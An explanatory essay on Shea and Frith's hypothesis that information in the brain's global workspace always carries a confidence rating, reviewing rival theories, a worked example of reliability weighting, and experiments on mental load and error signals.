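# Nicholas Shea and Chris Frith on why the global workspace needs metacognition

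## Two accounts of consciousness and the claim that joins them

In 2019 the philosopher Nicholas Shea and the neuroscientist Chris Frith proposed that whenever the human mind makes information available to many of its processes at once, that information carries a rating of how reliable it is. Their proposal, published in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* as an opinion article titled *The Global Workspace Needs Metacognition*, joined two accounts of consciousness that researchers usually pursue separately and sometimes treat as rivals.

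Shea is Professor of Philosophy at the University of London's Institute of Philosophy. He was elected a fellow of the British Academy in 2026, according to its page *Professor Nicholas Shea FBA*. Frith is an emeritus professor of neuropsychology at University College London and a fellow of Shea's institute. According to the Royal Society's *Professor Chris Frith FBA FMedSci FRS*, he has studied how people ascribe mental states to themselves and others, and how they tell each other about their experiences.

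In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block distinguished two senses of "consciousness", which Fleming, Dolan and Frith (2012) summarise in *Metacognition*. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, or what it is like to be in a state, such as how a toothache feels or how red looks. Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning, report and the control of action. A driver who sees a red light, can say so, and brakes because of it is access conscious of the light. Whether access and experience always go together is disputed.

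Shea and Frith's claim is about access. They define a conscious state as part of a person's subjective experience, which they understand in terms of global availability. They do not explain in the paper why experience feels like anything.

### Global workspace theory

The workspace idea goes back to Bernard Baars's 1988 book *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness*. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), a commentary on research into a language model, outlines it as follows. The brain contains many specialised processors, for vision, language, the control of movement and so on. Each runs fast, in parallel with the others and largely closed off from them. This works well for routine jobs but badly when a new problem needs the expertise of several processors together, because they have no common place to exchange results.

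A global workspace is a limited-capacity mechanism that makes the results of some specialised processes available to others. These processes work on their own inputs without awareness, and their results compete to enter the workspace. The winning result stays active for a while and is then broadcast to the processes that can use it. In people, those include the processes that produce speech, which is why researchers rely so heavily on verbal report to find out what someone was conscious of.

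*What is consciousness, and could machines have it?* (Dehaene, Lau and Kouider, 2017) illustrates the difference with a low-fuel light. A driver who notices the light can mention it, remember it and start looking for a petrol station. But the signal doesn't reach the car's other systems, so the engine burns fuel as before and the car goes past petrol stations even if its GPS map shows where they are.

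Much mental work happens without broadcast. If an experimenter flashes the digit "4" too briefly for anyone to notice, people still process the written word "four" more efficiently when it appears a moment later, so the unseen digit must have reached the systems that handle meaning. Chained operations such as 3 × 4 + 2 seem to require conscious perception. In the studies that Dehaene and colleagues review, people could carry a result from one step to the next only with information they had consciously perceived.

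Dehaene and Naccache, with the neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux, also proposed that the workspace is physically made up of neurons with long-range connections, which are spread through the brain but denser in the prefrontal cortex and a few other regions. When a stimulus crosses the threshold of awareness, activity in this network jumps after about 250 milliseconds into a sustained and widespread state, which they call ignition. A stimulus below the threshold causes only local activity that soon fades. Because the workspace has limited capacity, attending to one item can delay awareness of another by hundreds of milliseconds or prevent it, which is why people absorbed in a task can fail to see someone in a gorilla suit.

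Shea and Frith treat the workspace as a form of working memory. Researchers disagree about whether a person must be conscious of an item merely to keep it in working memory. They disagree less about whether consciousness is needed for working-memory manipulation, which means comparing, combining or altering items held in mind. Shea and Frith therefore assume only that manipulation needs global broadcast, and base their claim on that assumption.

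### Metacognition and higher-order theory

In metacognition, one mental state or process represents or evaluates another. Fleming and colleagues give the example of asking people for Elton John's real name. Many feel sure that they know it but can't produce it. The feeling is about their own memory, and it can be right or wrong whether or not they ever recall the name. In laboratory studies, participants usually answer a question about a stimulus, such as whether there was a spot on the screen, and then rate how likely their answer is to be correct. Metacognitive accuracy is how well these ratings separate a person's correct answers from their errors.

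The link between metacognition and consciousness rests on an old intuition that a mental state cannot be conscious if the person has no way of tracking or reflecting on it. Blindsight fits this intuition. Some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex can locate objects in a part of the visual field where they report seeing nothing, and they believe they are guessing. But blindsight fits the workspace account equally well, since these patients cannot report what guides their answers. They have lost both availability and self-assessment, so we cannot tell from blindsight which of the two matters for consciousness, or whether they can be separated at all.

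Shea and Frith are most concerned with confidence, a form of metacognition that represents how likely another representation is to be correct, or how reliable it is. Many probabilities in the brain don't meet this definition. For example, a visual system that estimates the direction of a moving object may assign a probability to every possible direction, but these probabilities are about the object, not about how reliable the estimate is.

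A confidence rating also differs from a higher-order thought, though the two are easy to confuse. When a driver makes out a red traffic light through fog, her percept has the content that the light is red. A confidence rating adds something like "this is probably right", which attaches a property to the percept without having to repeat its content. A higher-order thought would be "I am seeing red", which restates the content and also represents the driver as the one seeing it.

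Higher-order theory is the view that a state is conscious only if the mind also represents itself as being in that state. In *Understanding the Higher-Order Approach to Consciousness*, Brown, Lau and LeDoux (2019) derive it from the principle, which they regard as common sense, that if someone is in no way aware of being in a state, there is nothing it is like for that person to be in it. The higher-order thought can be simple, and in most versions it is itself unconscious. Most defenders of the theory do not equate consciousness with metacognition or confidence. The philosopher David Rosenthal, whose version has been the most influential, gives the example of the tip-of-the-tongue feeling, which is metacognitive but does not make anyone aware of the missing memory.

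Brown and colleagues count global workspace theory as a first-order theory because broadcast passes along essentially the same signal and creates no new representation of it. They rightly put Shea and Frith's view in a separate category, "Global Workspace Plus Metacognition", and say it is not a higher-order theory. They also list it as requiring explicit metacognition, which could mislead, because on Shea and Frith's account the rating is present whether or not anyone asks for it, and nobody has to stop and judge how sure they are. Shea and Frith do hold that the rating is globally available, so reasoning can draw on it.

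### The case for keeping the two apart

The 2017 review in *Science* that contains the fuel-light example is the fullest statement of the view that Shea and Frith oppose. Dehaene and colleagues think that the word "consciousness" conflates two kinds of computation, which they label C1 and C2. C1 is global availability, the selection of information for broadcast. C2 is self-monitoring, the ability of a system to obtain information about its own processing, including a sense of certainty or error. They call C1 and C2 "orthogonal dimensions" and hold that either can occur without the other, although they accept that in humans both depend on the prefrontal cortex.

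They cite skilled typists as an example of C2 without C1. These typists slow down after hitting a wrong key even when they don't notice the mistake, so some part of the typing system has registered an error that the typist can't report. Their example of C1 without C2 comes from memory. A recollection can come to mind and be available for report and reasoning without any accurate evaluation of how reliable it is, which results in false memories.

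They also offer a reason to expect this second kind of case. Unconscious perception works with many possibilities at once and estimates how likely each one is, but only one sample at a time enters the workspace. Suppose a driver's visual system assigns a probability of 60 per cent to "dog" and 40 per cent to "fox". The driver is aware only of a dog, and the probabilities may be lost. People then feel surer of what they saw than the evidence warrants.

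The evidence from typists does not count against Shea and Frith's view, because they agree that metacognition can occur outside the workspace. The memory case bears directly on their claim, but it is weaker than it looks. Someone with a false memory often feels quite sure of it, so they are still evaluating the memory, though inaccurately. As Shea and Frith reply, errors in confidence do not show that confidence is missing. The sampling argument has a similar problem. Overconfident people have confidence, and a system could discard the full spread of odds while keeping a single figure for reliability. Shea and Frith agree that the workspace receives one compressed estimate and not the whole range of alternatives.

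But if this reply counts any confidence rating, however poor, then even very bad calibration is not evidence against the hypothesis, and its defenders need some other evidence that a rating is there. The question is then one for experiments on people, whose confidence should track their performance at least roughly.

Dehaene and colleagues see benefits in combining C1 and C2. Once information about confidence enters the workspace, a person can hold on to it, reason with it and pass it on. They think a mind may or may not combine the two for a given item, whereas Shea and Frith say that it does so for every item.

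Frith had earlier co-authored a paper closer to the opposing view. Shea and Frith list four works that treat global availability and metacognition as dissociable, including that 2012 paper, by Stephen Fleming, Raymond Dolan and Frith. Fleming and colleagues mapped the field along three independent dimensions: access consciousness, whether a behaviour concerns the world or the person's own earlier response, and whether the mind represents its own states in producing that behaviour. They noted that in many tasks people are access conscious of a stimulus but only respond to it or classify it, without judging their own performance. They cited the same typists for the opposite case.

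But they also wrote that how independent these dimensions are was still an empirical question. The 2019 hypothesis is one answer. On Shea and Frith's view, a person who classifies a picture without saying how certain they are may still have a percept with a confidence rating attached.

Dehaene's position has also shifted slightly. Dehaene and Naccache now write that a system must maintain a model of its own capacities in order to route information flexibly, and they identify this with C2. This ties self-monitoring more closely to the workspace's function than the term "orthogonal" suggested in 2017. But the requirement applies to the system as a whole, and they do not go as far as claiming that each broadcast item has its own rating.

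### What the hypothesis says

Shea and Frith join the two accounts with this claim: "Representations in the global workspace always have a metacognitive component". The component may be part of the representation or may accompany it. They usually mean confidence, but they allow for other components, such as fluency, the speed and ease with which a percept or memory comes to mind. An item in the workspace thus represents some state of the world and its own reliability, and broadcast makes both available.

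Shea and Frith claim that everything in the workspace has a metacognitive component, but they accept that some things outside it have one too. For example, when people judge an object's size by sight and touch together, an automatic process weights each sense by its precision. This makes the claim harder to test, because experimenters can't expect confidence to be present in conscious information and absent from unconscious information. Finding confidence in unconscious processing would neither support nor refute the claim.

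Shea and Frith say that there is no conceptual or necessary connection between global availability and metacognition. They accept that a system could reason and make decisions without keeping track of reliability, but they argue that it would do so less well, and that human minds, which use confidence in many other places, probably use it in the global workspace too.

The restriction to access matters because critics of both parent theories deny that either explains experience. In a 2018 letter to *Science*, Olivia Carter and colleagues objected that neither global availability nor metacognition is necessary or sufficient for subjective experience. Dehaene and colleagues answered that this begs the question, since experience might consist of nothing beyond such processing. Brown and colleagues support the objection with a memory task in which people can hold a few abstract shapes in mind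 for several seconds, and use them, whether or not they picture them vividly. The information is globally available either way, so availability alone does not seem to account for the difference in what the task is like. Attaching a confidence rating to each shape would not obviously account for it either, and Shea and Frith do not claim that it would.

Within those limits, "always" is still a strong word. If confidence makes the workspace more effective, that is a reason to expect ratings there, but evolved systems do not have every feature that would help them. One clear case of people comparing or combining items in mind with no rating attached would refute the hypothesis as worded. A weaker version, that ratings usually accompany what the mind broadcasts, could still be true.

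## The argument that shared information needs a confidence rating

The argument grew out of earlier work on how people cooperate. In *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition* (2014), published five years before the workspace paper, Shea, Frith and four colleagues asked why humans can say "I'm sure" or "I'm doubtful". Many animals behave as if they keep track of how reliable their perceptions are, and unconscious processes in people do much the same, so it isn't obvious what conscious confidence adds. They suggested that its function is to help people cooperate. If two hunters disagree about where a rabbit is, each has information about how reliable their own view is, but not the other's. They can weigh the two opinions properly only if they tell each other how sure they are. In experiments the paper cites, pairs of people who judged a visual display together did better when they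 shared their confidence.

Shea and Frith apply the same reasoning to a single mind. The workspace brings together items from different sources, such as vision, memory and emotion. Some of these items conflict and others support each other. To reach a good conclusion, a person has to weigh each item by its reliability. The processes that weigh the items operate on the contents of the workspace, so the reliability ratings must be available there too. Shea and Frith note that Dehaene had himself argued for attaching confidence ratings to information that people share with each other.

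The argument about two people does not carry over directly to one. In 2014 Shea and colleagues thought that a single brain could mostly manage without conscious confidence, because its learning processes have direct access to the internal cues and can learn from experience which system is reliable. The workspace needs something more because it can combine items for the first time. The brain has had no chance to learn how much weight to give each item in a new combination, so it helps if each comes with a confidence rating.

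### Inputs, transitions and outputs

Shea and Frith argue from a simple model, which they illustrate with the problem of when and how to shake someone's hand. One specialised system, for reaching and grasping, works out how easy a handshake would be. Another, for social cognition, infers whether the other person expects one. Both process a great deal of information unconsciously and may represent a full range of possibilities with a probability for each. Each system broadcasts a single compressed estimate, such as the most likely possibility, and a confidence rating, which together serve as the model's inputs.

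In the transitions, the person compares and combines the estimates to reach a decision. If the handshake looks easy but the other person's expectations are hard to read, it may be better to wait for a sign. In the outputs that follow, specialised systems use the decision to move the hand, or the person explains why it seemed right to hold back. The confidence people report at this stage can differ from the rating in the workspace, because they adjust what they say depending on who is listening and what they stand to gain.

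Shea and Frith give two reasons for the compression. A well-chosen summary communicates better than the full detail, and planning several steps ahead would otherwise be too complex. Compression also makes a separate confidence rating useful. A full range of probabilities already shows how uncertain an estimate is by how spread out it is, but a system that discards the spread needs another way to represent that uncertainty. Shea and Frith leave open how the brain gets from the full range to a single rating.

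### Why weighting by reliability helps

Suppose a walker wants to know how far away a gate is. The estimate from sight is 10 metres, with a variance of 1, and the estimate from memory is 14 metres, with a variance of 4. Variance is the average squared error, so sight is typically off by about 1 metre and memory by about 2. Suppose also that neither source is consistently too high or too low, and that their errors are independent.

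The best way to combine the estimates is to weight each by 1 divided by its variance, which gives sight a weight of 1 and memory a weight of 0.25:

(1 × 10 + 0.25 × 14) / (1 + 0.25) = 10.8 metres

The variance of the result is 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8, which is lower than either source's variance. A plain average gives 12 metres with a variance of (1 + 4) / 4 = 1.25, which is worse than sight alone. A walker who cannot tell which source is more reliable would therefore do better to ignore her memory than to average it in.

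| Method | Estimate (metres) | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Sight alone | 10 | 1 |
| Memory alone | 14 | 4 |
| Plain average | 12 | 1.25 |
| Weighted by reliability | 10.8 | 0.8 |
| Weights the wrong way round | 13.2 | 2.6 |

In the last row, the walker trusts her memory four times as much as her sight, and the result is worse than a plain average. A bad rating can therefore do more harm than no rating, so the argument gives a reason to expect ratings only if they track accuracy reasonably well.

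A fixed rule such as "trust sight four times as much as memory" would give the right answer here without any rating on the individual items. But if fog raises the variance of sight to 16, the same rule gives an estimate with a variance of 10.4, compared with 4 for memory alone and 3.2 for the correct weights. Reliability changes from one occasion to the next, so each percept needs its own rating, not just a rating for the sense that produced it.

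Confidence ratings on single items aren't always enough, though. If the walker's memory comes from an earlier look at the gate from the same misleading angle, the two estimates may share an error, and combining them will help less than it would if their errors were independent. To allow for this, she would also need to know how the estimates are related.

### A common currency

The two distances were both in metres, but most of the items that people have to combine have no unit in common. Shea and Frith suggest that confidence can supply a common currency, and their example is the standard score, (X − μ)/σ, where X is a value, μ is the average to compare it with, and σ is the standard deviation. Suppose a sound seems 6 decibels louder than usual to someone whose impressions of loudness have a standard deviation of 3 decibels. Its standard score is 2. If a lamp seems 10 units brighter than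 usual, and the person's impressions of brightness have a standard deviation of 10 units, its score is 1. The person therefore has better evidence of a change in the sound than in the lamp, even though decibels and units of brightness can't be compared directly.

According to Shea and Frith, a model in which people share their confidence as standard scores explains well how pairs combine their judgements. But a standard score merges the size of a signal with its reliability. A score of 2 could come from a large change that someone heard badly or a small change that they heard well. This doesn't matter when someone only has to choose between two options, and the score itself can then serve as a confidence rating. But the score is no use to the walker, who needs the distance and its variance separately. A specialised system could also use σ to calculate the score and then broadcast only the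 score. So the need for a common currency shows that the brain must use reliability somewhere, but not that a separate rating must reach the workspace.

Shea and Frith also cite evidence that information changes format when it enters working memory. Reaching for an object in view requires its exact position relative to the body. After a delay, people's grasp depends more on relative size. Patients with optic ataxia, who reach inaccurately for objects in front of them, improve if they have to wait before reaching. Patients with visual form agnosia, who have trouble recognising shapes, can reach for an object in view but struggle once it has disappeared. These findings fit the idea of a common format for working memory, though they don't show that the format includes confidence.

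Everyday reasoning often involves no measurements. In Shea and Frith's example, someone sees a Hershey bar and thinks of buying it for a nephew, Jack, who likes candy bars but is allergic to nuts. The shopper isn't confident that the bar is free of nuts, but is very confident of regretting the purchase if Jack has a reaction, and so doesn't buy it. If "Jack likes candy bars" and "this bar has no nuts" had both come to mind simply as facts, the shopper would have had no reason to hesitate. The decision also depends on how serious a reaction would be, so someone who was 95 per cent sure that the bar was safe might still not buy it.

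Doubt can also come from the reasoning itself. A person solving an anagram can see the letters clearly and still be unsure of the solution, so the confidence rating on a conclusion can't always come from the ratings on the inputs.

### From "works better" to "always"

Shea and Frith concede that a system could reason without tracking reliability, so they can argue only that tracking it is likely. They cite computational models in which the benefits of tracking confidence justify the resources it uses, and they note that the brain already weights information by reliability within each sense, across the senses and in the control of movement. These are good reasons to expect confidence ratings in the workspace in general, but weaker reasons to expect one on every item.

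Some mental work, however, does not involve weighing pieces of information against each other. Someone who reverses the digits of a familiar phone number in their head is practically certain of each digit, and no digit competes with another. Ratings would not change the result, so the functional argument does not explain why the digits should have them.

A defender of "always" could reply that a specialised system cannot predict how other systems will use its output. Baars, Geld and Kozma (2021), in *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex*, compare broadcast to a fire alarm, which goes out to everyone because nobody knows in advance who will need to respond. The same percept might be used in a sum or in a decision about a child's allergy. It may be simpler for the brain to rate everything than to work out which items will need a rating.

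That reply makes universal ratings a sensible design, but the brain might instead assess reliability only when a conflict arises, by going back to the source. This would work better for a memory, which a person can try to recall again, than for a glimpse of something that has gone. Ratings may also take up some of the workspace's limited capacity. Shea and colleagues cite evidence that people under mental load stop using several cues to reliability and rely on a single summary. If a heavier load could remove the summary too, while the person went on comparing items, then items would not always carry a rating. The functional argument can't rule out either possibility, so evidence such as automatic error signals matters.

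### Metacognition or probability

Even if information about reliability reaches the workspace, it may not amount to metacognition. The variance of 4 on the walker's memory could be read as a fact about the gate (it is probably between 12 and 16 metres away) or about the memory (it is likely to be out by about 2 metres), and the arithmetic is the same either way.

Shea and Frith choose the second interpretation. They argue that the right weight for an item depends largely on the reliability of the process that produced it, and that the brain uses confidence to control its own processing. Shea and colleagues set out a test for this in 2014. Suppose the average firing rate of a group of neurons represents the length of a line. The variance across the group then carries information about how reliable that representation is. If the brain uses the variance to set how much influence the representation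 has, they count the variance as a metacognitive representation.

This standard is loose enough to include the automatic process that combines sight and touch, which many philosophers would hesitate to call metacognition. Carruthers and Williams (2019) hold that metacognition must control other cognition in a way that involves representing it. They allow that the representation might be nonconceptual and more like perception than thought. Proust (2019) defends a more permissive view, arguing that people and animals can reliably monitor their own cognitive activity without representing their mental states as mental states.

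Uncertainty about a boat's distance can come from the boat's movement or from the observer's perception. A boat swinging at anchor may really vary between 12 and 16 metres away, while a still boat may be hard to see through fog. The uncertainty could be equally large in both cases, but a clearer view would remove it only in the fog. Someone who waits for a clearer view in the fog, but not when the boat is swinging, is treating the uncertainty in the fog as a fact about their own perception. Shea and Frith accept a version of this distinction, since they say that precision becomes metacognitive when a system treats it as reflecting noise in its own processing.

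People can clearly make this distinction when they stop to think. But the functional argument doesn't establish that every item in the workspace has a rating that works this way, because the weighting would work equally well with plain probabilities about the world. If the workspace contains only plain probabilities, Shea and Frith have improved global workspace theory but have not connected it to metacognition.

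### Objections and alternatives from other theorists

Baars and colleagues reply to Shea and Frith that Baars had already described two kinds of metacognition in 1988, and that both follow from workspace theory. In the conscious kind, people think about their own experiences, as when they edit a text. In the unconscious kind, specialised processes monitor the workspace and interrupt if they detect a problem. For example, while someone looks at a bush in strong sunlight, an unconscious snake detector may pick out a real snake among the shadows of the branches.

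This shows that the workspace had already been linked to metacognition, but it doesn't anticipate the 2019 claim. The snake detector reacts to what the workspace broadcasts, whereas Shea and Frith's confidence rating is part of the broadcast, so every process that receives the item can use the rating. Baars and colleagues also say that a workspace enables metacognition, which could be true even if many items involved no metacognition.

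Their other objection is that flow, the state of complete absorption in an activity, may be a counterexample. People in flow seem to engage in very little metacognition, and afterwards they find it hard to remember having judged their own performance. Baars and colleagues suggest that absorption uses up the limited capacity that conscious metacognition would need.

Shea and Frith can answer that confidence does not require reflection. A climber absorbed in a route may put weight on a doubtful hold more slowly than on a solid one without thinking "I'm not sure about this". Baars and colleagues accept that unconscious metacognition may continue during absorption, since a fire alarm can still interrupt the absorbed state. But Shea and Frith need more than monitoring by a process outside the workspace, because on their account the confidence rating is available throughout it. Absorbed states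 would be a good test of the hypothesis if researchers could measure confidence without ending the absorption by asking about it.

Dehaene's group did not adopt the proposal. In *Hierarchical architecture of conscious processing and subjective experience*, Panagiotaropoulos, Wang and Dehaene (2020) still described self-monitoring as a second, "largely orthogonal" level of processing, though they thought the two levels might partly share brain networks.

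The psychologist Axel Cleeremans and his colleagues also tried to reconcile the workspace with metacognition, but they started from metacognition. In *Learning to be conscious* (Cleeremans, Achoui and colleagues, 2020), they propose that the brain continually learns to redescribe its own activity to itself. One network learns about the world, and another learns to describe the first network's internal states. These descriptions can include how likely a representation is to be correct, whether it is a belief or a hope, and what emotional value it has. The workspace may simply result from many such redescriptions, which put information into a form that other systems can use.

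Shea and Frith argue that information in the workspace needs a confidence rating because people have to combine it. Cleeremans and colleagues argue that the mind has a workspace because it represents its own states. Their theory is also more ambitious, since it aims to explain phenomenal consciousness. It has the advantage of describing how a brain might learn to produce confidence ratings, but it gives no separate reason to think that every item in the workspace must have one.

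### Confidence in the steps of reasoning

Shea has since extended the idea to other parts of thinking. In *Concept-metacognition* (2019), he considered whether people have a sense of how dependable their concepts are. His 2024 paper on inference is the closest successor to the workspace argument and discusses the kind of doubt the anagram illustrates.

In *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, Shea starts from an example by the philosopher Paul Boghossian. Whenever an anxious man thinks "I'm having so much fun", he finds himself concluding that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second, but the second doesn't seem to him to follow. In ordinary reasoning the conclusion does seem to follow, which Shea explains by a feeling of reliability that accompanies the step. He proposes that this feeling accompanies all inferences between conscious representations.

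Shea illustrates the feeling that an inference is reliable with two valid arguments about cards. In the first, any card that is green at the top is red at the bottom; this card is green at the top, so it is red at the bottom. In the second, any card that is blue at the top is yellow at the bottom; this card is not yellow at the bottom, so it is not blue at the top. Most people find the first argument easier, and Shea suggests that it also feels more reliable. The feeling affects how much they trust the conclusion and whether they stop to check it. It changes with experience, so students who take a logic course gradually become more comfortable with the second pattern.

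This fills a gap in the 2019 model, which rated the items in the workspace but covered the operations on them in less detail. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure of a premise, and the step from it gives a true conclusion 80 per cent of the time when the premise is true. With no other evidence for the conclusion, they should be only about 72 per cent sure of it. So they need some measure of the step's reliability as well as their confidence in the premise.

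Shea also says more about whether such signals are metacognitive. He argues that the feeling has a content like "this transition is reliable", even in a child or an animal with no concept of reliability. His reason is that the feeling roughly tracks whether a kind of inference has gone well in the past and makes the thinker more or less cautious accordingly. This is a better argument for metacognition than the weighting of estimates, because the reliability of an inference is a fact about thinking rather than about cards.

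The evidence for this feeling is still indirect. In most of the reasoning experiments Shea cites, researchers measured how right a conclusion felt to people, which depends heavily on how quickly the answer comes to mind and how plausible it is. When people hear that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 in total and that the bat costs $1 more than the ball, many immediately answer that the ball costs 10 cents. That answer feels right to them, but the correct answer is 5 cents. To test Shea's proposal, researchers would have to separate people's confidence in the reasoning step from their confidence in the answer.

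## Evidence from experiments on people

The simplest way to look for confidence in the workspace is to ask people how confident they are. In visual working-memory tasks, people's confidence at least roughly tracks their accuracy. Shea and Frith take this as a sign that working memory holds more than a single best guess about each item. But people might work out a confidence rating only when an experimenter asks for one. Fleming and colleagues also point out that someone can base a confidence judgement on information about the stimulus alone, without representing their own decision.

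People's confidence is more accurate when a stimulus was present than when there was nothing to see. Shea and Frith's explanation is that a percept comes with a degree of certainty, whereas an absent stimulus produces no percept and so gives people little on which to base their confidence. This is plausible, but people can also report and act on the thought that nothing was there. That thought therefore belongs in the workspace too, though its confidence rating is apparently less accurate than a percept's.

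### Mental load

If confidence ratings depend on the workspace, they should get worse when the workspace is busy with something else. Maniscalco and Lau (2015), in *Manipulation of working memory contents selectively impairs metacognitive sensitivity*, tested a version of this idea on students at Columbia University. On each trial, a student saw one letter or four and had to remember them in alphabetical order. Two patches of visual noise then appeared for 33 milliseconds. The student chose the patch that contained a striped pattern, rated their confidence from 1 to 4, and answered a memory question, such as whether T was the third letter in the alphabetised string.

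A demanding memory task can make people worse at seeing the stripes, which makes their confidence less informative. To allow for this, Maniscalco and Lau calculated two numbers. The first, d′, measures how well a student could tell which side the stripes were on. The second, meta-d′, is the d′ you would expect from someone whose confidence ratings were as informative as that student's. If the ratings make full use of the information behind the choice, the ratio meta-d′/d′ is 1. A lower ratio means some of the information was lost. The table gives the average ratios for the 22 students in the first experiment and the 29 in the second, after Maniscalco and Lau excluded one outlier from each.

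| Letters to remember | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Four, mostly in order already | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Four, mostly out of order | 0.54 | 0.46 |

Scrambled strings lowered the ratio, but students found the stripes about as well as they did with ordered strings. Remembering four letters instead of one made no difference to the ratio if the letters were mostly in order. This fits Shea and Frith's claim, which is about manipulating items and not merely holding them.

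The comparison has weaknesses. Every student had the same instruction to alphabetise, and Maniscalco and Lau sorted the strings into easy and hard ones in the analysis. Students answered the memory question as quickly and accurately after scrambled strings as after ordered ones, so their answers provide no independent evidence that the scrambled strings took more work. They also had two and a half seconds to sort the letters before the patches appeared, and some may have finished by then. Still, the effect appeared in both experiments.

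Shea and Frith predict that making people manipulate more information in working memory should always impair their metacognitive accuracy. The results since then have been mixed. Konishi, Compain and colleagues (2020), in *Resilience of perceptual metacognition in a dual-task paradigm*, analysed data from 87 people across four experiments. The participants watched a cloud of 200 dots, half of them white and the rest red or blue. They judged whether the white dots were moving up or down, whether there were more red dots or blue ones, or both, and rated their confidence in each answer. Doing both tasks slowed them down and made them worse at judging colour. But relative to their performance, their confidence stayed about as informative for motion and became more informative for colour, where the ratio rose from roughly 0.69 to 0.86 in the statistical model. None of the explanations that Konishi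 and colleagues checked, including slower responses and greater motivation, accounted for the rise.

A defender could say these experiments don't test the prediction, because nobody in them had to rearrange anything in memory. But Shea and Frith say perceptual decisions often involve comparing or manipulating items, and deciding whether red dots outnumber blue ones looks like a comparison. If that comparison counts as manipulation, the second task added to the load and the prediction failed. Otherwise, Shea and Frith have less reason to cite confidence in perceptual decisions as evidence about the workspace.

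A year later, Konishi and three colleagues reported in *Multitasking costs on metacognition in a triple-task paradigm* that multitasking did impair metacognition. Seventeen people followed a moving dot with a mouse, told friendly space invaders from angry ones, and listened for any digit that matched the one two places before it. They did these tasks separately or all at once, and about every 15 seconds they estimated how well they were doing. Their estimates matched their performance less closely when they did all three tasks at once. This was true even of the mouse task, where their performance did not get worse.

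The digit task requires people to keep updating what they hold in memory, so this experiment is closer to what Shea and Frith had in mind. But estimating one's performance over 15 seconds differs from knowing how far to trust a single percept. To make the estimate, people have to monitor their performance and remember what they noticed, and the extra tasks may have interfered with that.

Two other studies had different results. *Restricted Access to Working Memory Does Not Prevent Cumulative Score Improvement*, a 2022 study of cultural learning, found that extra demands on working memory had no significant effect on how informative people's confidence was. But their confidence was fairly uninformative to begin with, so it had little room to get worse. In *Cognitive Control and Metacognition* (2026), Guzda, Siedlecka and Gruszka ran experiments with 66 and 47 people, who named the colour of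 a printed word while ignoring its meaning. On some trials they also had to report the position of a line. In exploratory analyses, confidence was less informative on those trials, even relative to performance. But people only had to remember where the line was, and in Maniscalco and Lau's experiments, merely holding more items in memory did not make confidence less informative.

Load therefore impairs metacognition in some tasks but not others, so "always" is too strong. Even a consistent effect would not show that each item has a rating, because load might disrupt the process of judging confidence rather than an existing rating. Maniscalco and Lau suggest that alphabetising letters and judging confidence may both draw on the ability to apply decision rules.

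Too large an effect would also count against the hypothesis. If the ratio had fallen to zero while the students could still see and report the stripes, the result would have looked more like a conscious percept without a working confidence rating. With scrambled letters, the ratio fell to about 0.5, so the students' confidence still carried information.

### Error signals

Electrodes on the scalp can pick up a small negative voltage, called the error-related negativity, within about a tenth of a second of someone pressing the wrong button. Shea and Frith use this signal to answer the worry that people produce confidence ratings only on request. The signal is automatic, so they infer that the confidence information behind it is present whenever people respond to something they have consciously seen.

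Shea and Frith's main source is *Distinct brain mechanisms for conscious versus subliminal error detection* (Charles, Van Opstal and colleagues, 2013), which analysed data from 13 people in each of two experiments. A digit appeared for 16 milliseconds, and a ring of letters masked it after a delay of 16 to 100 milliseconds. Participants pressed a button to say whether the digit was smaller or larger than 5. They then reported whether they had seen the digit and whether they thought their answer was correct.

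The error signal appeared only when people said they had seen the digit. This was also true at a delay of 50 milliseconds, when they saw the digit on some trials and missed it on others. The display was the same on all of those trials, so a difference in the stimulus can't explain the result.

Shea and Frith cite this study as evidence that the signal occurs even when nobody has asked for a confidence judgement. But the experiment doesn't show this, because participants had to choose between "Correct" and "Error" on every trial and knew the question was coming. Shea and Frith may still be right that the signal is automatic, since researchers have recorded it in tasks without such a question.

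The signal may also not reflect a rating of the percept. Someone who clearly sees a 6 and presses "smaller" by mistake has no reason to doubt that it was a 6. The brain could detect this error by comparing the response with the one the person meant to make. Shea and Frith note that the signal is larger when people are less sure of a perceptual decision. This connects it to confidence, but not necessarily to a rating on every item.

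The signal also does not establish whether people know that they have made a mistake. *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness* lists several studies that found no relationship between the signal's size and whether people noticed their errors. In *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error-Related Negativity* (2025), Dumsky, Maier and colleagues found that people could become aware of an error without the signal. Awareness was associated with a later signal, the error positivity, which Shea and Frith mention only briefly. Since they hold that confidence is available for reasoning and report, the later signal may be better evidence for their view.

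Charles and colleagues also found metacognition for digits that people said they had not seen. These trials produced no error-related negativity, but participants were still better than chance at judging whether they had answered correctly. In the first experiment, which put them under heavy time pressure, their answers about unseen digits were no better than guesses, but they could still tell to some extent which guesses were right. Charles and colleagues suggest that people answered before their brains had finished processing the digit, and that the later information helped them judge the answer.

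They propose a conscious mechanism that detects errors on individual trials and an unconscious one that gives a rough statistical estimate of confidence. People don't seem inclined to use the unconscious one unprompted. In a pilot study, most participants pressed "Error" whenever they had not seen the digit. The experimenters had to explain that even a random guess would be right half the time.

### Evidence that people do not notice

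Shea and Frith accept that confidence also exists outside the workspace, so metacognition for unseen digits is consistent with their view. But they expect unseen information to contribute less reliably to the confidence people report, and they cite a 2014 experiment by Alexandra Vlassova and colleagues. According to Medical Xpress (2014), volunteers judged which way a group of grey dots was moving. On some trials the researchers had already shown them grey dots, along with moving coloured dots that kept them from noticing the grey ones. This hidden preview made their judgements more accurate but left their confidence unchanged.

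The final judgement was conscious and had a confidence rating, but the rating did not reflect all the evidence behind the judgement. This fits the idea that confidence mostly reflects what has reached the workspace. Two of Vlassova's co-authors later got a different result. *Measuring Intuition*, by Lufityanto, Donkin and Pearson, found that emotional information people did not consciously perceive raised both their accuracy and their confidence in a decision unrelated to emotion. The hypothesis is compatible with both results, so neither tests it.

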